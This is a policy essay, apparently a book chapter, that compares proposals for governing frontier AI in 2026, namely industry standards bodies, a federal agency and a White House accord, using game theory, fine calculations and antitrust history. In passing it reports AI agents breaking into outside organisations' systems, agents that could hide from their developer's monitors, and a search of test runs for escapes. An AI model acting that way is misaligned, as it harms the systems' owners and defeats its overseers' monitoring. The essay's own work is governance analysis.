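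### An industry body or a federal agency

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, proposes a standards body that would write the benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test those models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. Models below the benchmarks would be exempt.

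Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Hassabis's essay says only that the board would include independent experts, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants them to have a majority.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say what would make a slowdown necessary, so his proposal doesn't include a pause trigger.

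A review before release would also come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, which began in training or testing. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the plan, raises a similar objection but describes the plan as much better than nothing.

Within days, the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) adds that the SEC would oversee the new body. It calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, which seems too strong because FERC has similar authority over electricity standards. Neither agency's authority clearly extends to AI models, so Congress would probably have to act before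 an AI body could punish anyone.

The federal plan stalled. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

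The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but that the companies had not said how it would enforce them. Stan also reports that the companies gave up on federal oversight because a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

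Amodei argued for a federal agency in June. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and said the government should block or reverse the release of a model that does not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy paper from the same month, is more tentative. It lists several ways to block unsafe models and says governments could start with a lighter approach.

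One option would let an agency fine a developer, bar it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency would first have to find one of four violations. Three involve evaluations that are missing, poorly done or carried out by someone unsuitable. The fourth occurs when the developer or an independent evaluator finds that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

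Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency could be barred from acting on its own risk assessment. If an evaluator wrongly found the risk to be low, officials would then have little basis for acting, much as the SEC could do little about a bad credit rating. To address this, Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, which would at least stop companies from picking lenient ones.

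On November 30, Amodei extended his proposal to training. Officials would be able to block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That would be a public pause trigger, and it could apply to models that were never released.

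CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the voluntary White House accord agreed on December 3 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Amodei's federal regime | White House accord |
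|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The body | The body | Legislation and a federal agency | Each company |
| What happens if a model fails | Nothing compulsory at first; later, no US deployment | Not known | Officials could block it | No penalty in the accord |
| Government's role | Oversight and joint testing | None | Final decision, possibly subject to the courts | Meetings and encouragement |
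| Status in early December 2026 | Stalled in its federal form | Planned | Proposed | In force, with first deadlines on December 31 |

### Do companies know best, act fastest and keep their word?

The case for private standards depends on three claims: that companies know the most about their models, that rules must change faster than governments can change them, and that companies will follow the rules they write.

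Companies know the most about what their models can do. Nobody outside Anthropic could have searched 141,006 of its test runs for escapes. But outsiders found important things the companies had missed. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the two outside evaluators working inside OpenAI found a way for agents to hide from its monitors. Much of the companies' advantage comes from access, which they can share. Boeing's engineers also knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, but their knowledge didn't help the FAA because they didn't share it.

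Technical knowledge is also a poor basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital, but has no special authority to decide how much risk its patients should accept.

The argument from speed is stronger for tests than for thresholds. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter and eventually keeping some secret from developers, so that they can't train their models to pass them. A legislature couldn't do that, but it could set the level of danger that triggers a halt and let a technical body revise the tests. Australia seems to be planning something similar, since Piper Alderman says companies would have to respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

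Private rule-writing isn't always fast either. Three months after OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, the rewrite still seemed unfinished. The electricity industry moved fastest when FERC set a deadline.

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work in 2026 though no published rule clearly required it. In November, Anthropic also postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

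However, Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, and watchdogs have accused other companies of breaking their own promises. *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), a letter to Hassabis from the campaign group PauseAI, alleges that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the public transparency about safety testing that it had promised at Seoul. No authority was responsible for deciding whether the allegation was true.

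The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not provided the full "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. thezvi also points out that Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and doubts that any required risk report would be hard for a determined company to game.

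According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. If each of the accord's six signatories had a 90% chance of keeping a promise for a year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all six would keep it would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because one company's withdrawal would make the others more likely to follow.

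The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more favourable to the companies' commitments to the White House. It argues that voluntary commitments can adapt as AI changes, and that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break public promises. That threat would do little against a company that openly withdrew. Cato also welcomes companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, though the history of credit ratings suggests that this freedom is a weakness.

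### Why two companies might both drop a threshold

Two companies can abandon a threshold that both would prefer to keep. Suppose each has promised to halt training when a model becomes too dangerous. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 4, which combines profit, reputation and anything else the company values. If only one breaks it, that company gets ahead and receives 5, while the other receives 1. If both break it, they race and each gets 2.

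| | B keeps the threshold | B drops the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the threshold | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A drops the threshold | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its threshold, A gets 5 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping it. If B drops its threshold, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. A therefore gains 1 by dropping its threshold whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both drop their thresholds and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping them.

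Suppose a company that drops its threshold can expect a penalty of 1.5. If it drops the threshold alone, it gets 3.5, less than the 4 it would get if both companies kept theirs. If both drop theirs, each gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by keeping its own. Each company now does better by keeping its threshold whatever the other does, so neither pays the penalty. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if the regulator catches only one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

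A reward for keeping the threshold would work just as well. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which people choose to work at Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If safety attracted recruits and customers worth more than 1, the companies wouldn't need a regulator. But Amodei's evidence comes from his own company's hiring, and any advantage Anthropic gained didn't stop it from removing its promise to pause.

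The companies might also cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps its threshold until the other drops it, after which both race forever. A company that drops its threshold gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. It does better by keeping the threshold if it values each round at least one-third as much as the one before. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing and there is a next round. A company that expected self-improving AI to give it a permanent lead would have little reason to fear retaliation.

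OpenAI has described a similar problem. It said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out, Business Standard reports. Anthropic's six-week delay fits the example less well, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage without the threat of a penalty. It may value caution more than the example's payoffs reflect, or it may have thought its lead was safe.

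The table also leaves out costs to anyone other than the two companies. If both drop their thresholds and an accident costs the public 20, their payoffs stay at 2 unless someone makes them pay for the damage.

### Could a $1 million fine change the decision?

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The smallest company that can face it has annual revenue of just over $500 million and takes in $1 million in about 17.5 hours. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in less than 11 minutes.

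Suppose keeping a threshold would cost a company 1% of its annual revenue. For the smaller company, that is $5 million, so dropping the threshold would be unprofitable only if it led to more than five violations, each certain to bring the maximum fine. For the larger company, the cost is $500 million, which exceeds the $365 million it could be fined at most if a court counted every day of a year-long breach as a separate violation.

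So the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large developer, unless a court counts many more violations, for example one per user. The lawsuits that follow could matter more. A court ruling that a company broke its own safety rules would help plaintiffs argue that it had been careless, and might expose a listed company to claims that it had misled investors. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November.

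Anthropic's June framework recommends penalties that increase with global revenue and with repeated violations. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, already increases with revenue. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, enough to outweigh a $500 million gain if the chance of paying it were more than one in three.

### The case for public standards

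Supporters of public standards argue that companies' incentives conflict with safety, that the public bears the risk, and that the state can judge the danger and act in time.

The evidence for a conflict of incentives is strong. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Amodei largely accepts the point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thezvi quotes him as writing in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

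But companies have the same incentives when they lobby for public rules. Some critics say Amodei wants regulation so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Anthropic called one critic's account of Amodei's views "complete and utter nonsense". The worry that strict rules favor large developers is still reasonable, because they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated approval process requires.

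Exempting smaller companies protects startups, but not a company that has just crossed the thresholds and has to compete with established ones. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and also either have AI revenue above $500 million or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Officials should therefore be most suspicious of rules that describe what the largest companies already do, as CSIS said the early state laws did.

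The public bears much of the risk. The organisations whose systems the agents entered in 2026 had not agreed to take part in a test. Liability can shift some of the cost of such harm back to the companies, and Amodei wants to keep existing liability law even for companies that comply with new safety rules. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and a court can't award damages until after one has happened.

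This is a good argument for letting elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be. The public would also lose medicines and other benefits if a threshold were too low. Elected officials' opinions vary widely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, while President Trump has argued for lighter rules.

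The claim that the state can judge and act in time is the weakest of the three. The government restricted Anthropic's models within three days of their launch in June, so it can act quickly. But Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) says the order applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, a result that officials either hadn't foreseen or had accepted.

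The next case went more smoothly. Axios reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. Officials seem to have learned from the earlier case, but this arrangement depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on unpublished rules.

Money and staff are a more lasting problem, since the American testing centre has a small budget and no permanent head. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, under which evaluators could not block a model. The report argues that most of what the plan needs, including threshold definitions and institutions to assess models, doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build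 much of it.

A president could also use the agency for political ends. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. This risk justifies protecting an agency from political control, or making it go to court before it stops a model, as Anthropic suggests. It is a weaker reason to let companies set the thresholds, because they have their own conflict of interest.

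### Regulating themselves to avoid a law

Companies may also create their own rules to prevent the government from imposing stricter ones. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett developed this theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of corporate environmental policy. Their theory starts from the cost to the public of organising and campaigning for a law.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If they voluntarily provide protection worth 7, the law would add only 3, so the public has no reason to campaign. Both sides can be better off, because companies avoid the law and the public gets 7 instead of the 6 it would have had after paying for the campaign. But if the campaign cost only 1, perhaps because a disaster had already made people angry, companies would have to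 offer protection worth more than 9 to prevent it.

The theory predicts that companies will do more when a law seems more likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found evidence for this among American companies, which cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members. The threat of a law can therefore improve private standards even if the law never passes.

AI companies' behaviour partly fits. They planned a standards body in a year of incidents and new state laws, and the body would cover some of the same subjects as those laws. The threat has probably grown since the November elections. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the industry coalition Chamber of Progress is already appealing to the new Congress, in which Democrats take the majority in January.

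However, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for binding federal rules, which makes it less likely that they are trying to prevent them. They may instead want to shape the law, or to replace varied state laws with a single federal one. The second motive fits Anthropic poorly, because Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company's motives are hard to infer from its proposals, and people in the same company may have different motives.

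The theory also works better for pollution than for AI thresholds. A factory that has installed expensive filters will probably keep using them after the campaign for a law fades, but an AI company can quickly rewrite a threshold. If voluntary promises persuade legislators to wait, companies could weaken those promises once public attention fades. Legislators could guard against this by passing a law that takes effect automatically if a company withdraws from the private standard.

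### Antitrust objections and replies

A standards body run by competitors raises two antitrust problems. The companies might agree to compete less, or they might write rules that keep smaller rivals out.

The power to coordinate a slowdown is the clearest example of the first problem, and it faces the same legal obstacle as Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to train fewer models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally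 challenging" and would need government support.

The companies can fairly reply that common tests don't themselves limit output, and that courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against the harm to competition. They could also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular plan. Alternatively, the body could share test results and let each company decide alone whether to pause, but then the companies couldn't be sure that their rivals would pause too. The safest solution is still for a government to order the slowdown.

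Smaller developers, such as Cohere, have more reason to worry about exclusion. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its widely adopted electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest steel conduit maker was not immune from antitrust liability for this.

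An AI standards body could do something similar by choosing tests that suit its founders' models or by requiring safeguards that an open model can't have. Hassabis's independent majority and seats for open-source representatives would make this harder. So would a rule like the one for electricity standards, under which FERC doesn't defer to the industry on competition.

Both problems are worse without government oversight. FINRA has some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises its rules, although that didn't protect the Nasdaq dealers' informal convention on prices. A private authority run by three of the largest AI developers would have no comparable protection. The companies avoided a political obstacle by going ahead without the government, but doing so weakened their legal position.

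### Which conditions from history apply to AI?

INPO had few members, a reputation they all shared, a strong regulator behind it and inspections that produced a common grade. These conditions are a reasonable checklist for an AI body, though nobody has shown which of them mattered most.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear executives did. But every American nuclear utility joined INPO, while reports of the planned AI authority name only three founders. Meta and SpaceX signed the White House accord but are not among the three, and Chinese developers are in neither group. More AI developers could also emerge as the cost of training a capable model falls, whereas a new company can't easily build a nuclear plant.

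The developers only partly share a reputation. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is how nuclear executives learned to think about one another's accidents. But AI companies compete for the same customers, which nuclear utilities usually didn't, so one company's scandal can benefit another. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, Anthropic's shares rose 17% in a day in the same month that California sued OpenAI. Although share prices move for many reasons, investors do not seem to have treated the suit as a disaster for the whole industry, but they might treat a much worse accident as one.

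The planned authority would have no strong regulator behind it. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* makes this objection: "You need an SEC to your FINRA." The Peach Bottom case supports it, since INPO's warnings achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. California can fine companies and the European Commission can recall models, but neither has agreed to act on the authority's findings. Without that agreement, the authority's strongest penalty might be expulsion, which the chemical industry's association seems never to have used.

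Developers have no agreed measurements for thresholds either, although they have started to propose some. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on "perplexity" and other measures, Asianet Newsable reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and lower scores mean better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross the limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

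Perplexity is much more precise than a phrase like "many hardened" systems, and an outsider could check it by running each company's model on the same secret text. But the score changes with the text and with how a model divides words into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. Perplexity is also only loosely related to danger. After training a model to predict text, a developer can give it tools and use reinforcement learning to make it much better at hacking, without improving its perplexity. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow the growth of general ability but miss the agents that caused most of the trouble in 2026. Inspectors at a nuclear plant could watch the operators at work, and an AI body would need a similar check on what agents do, such as unannounced tests and full access to their logs.
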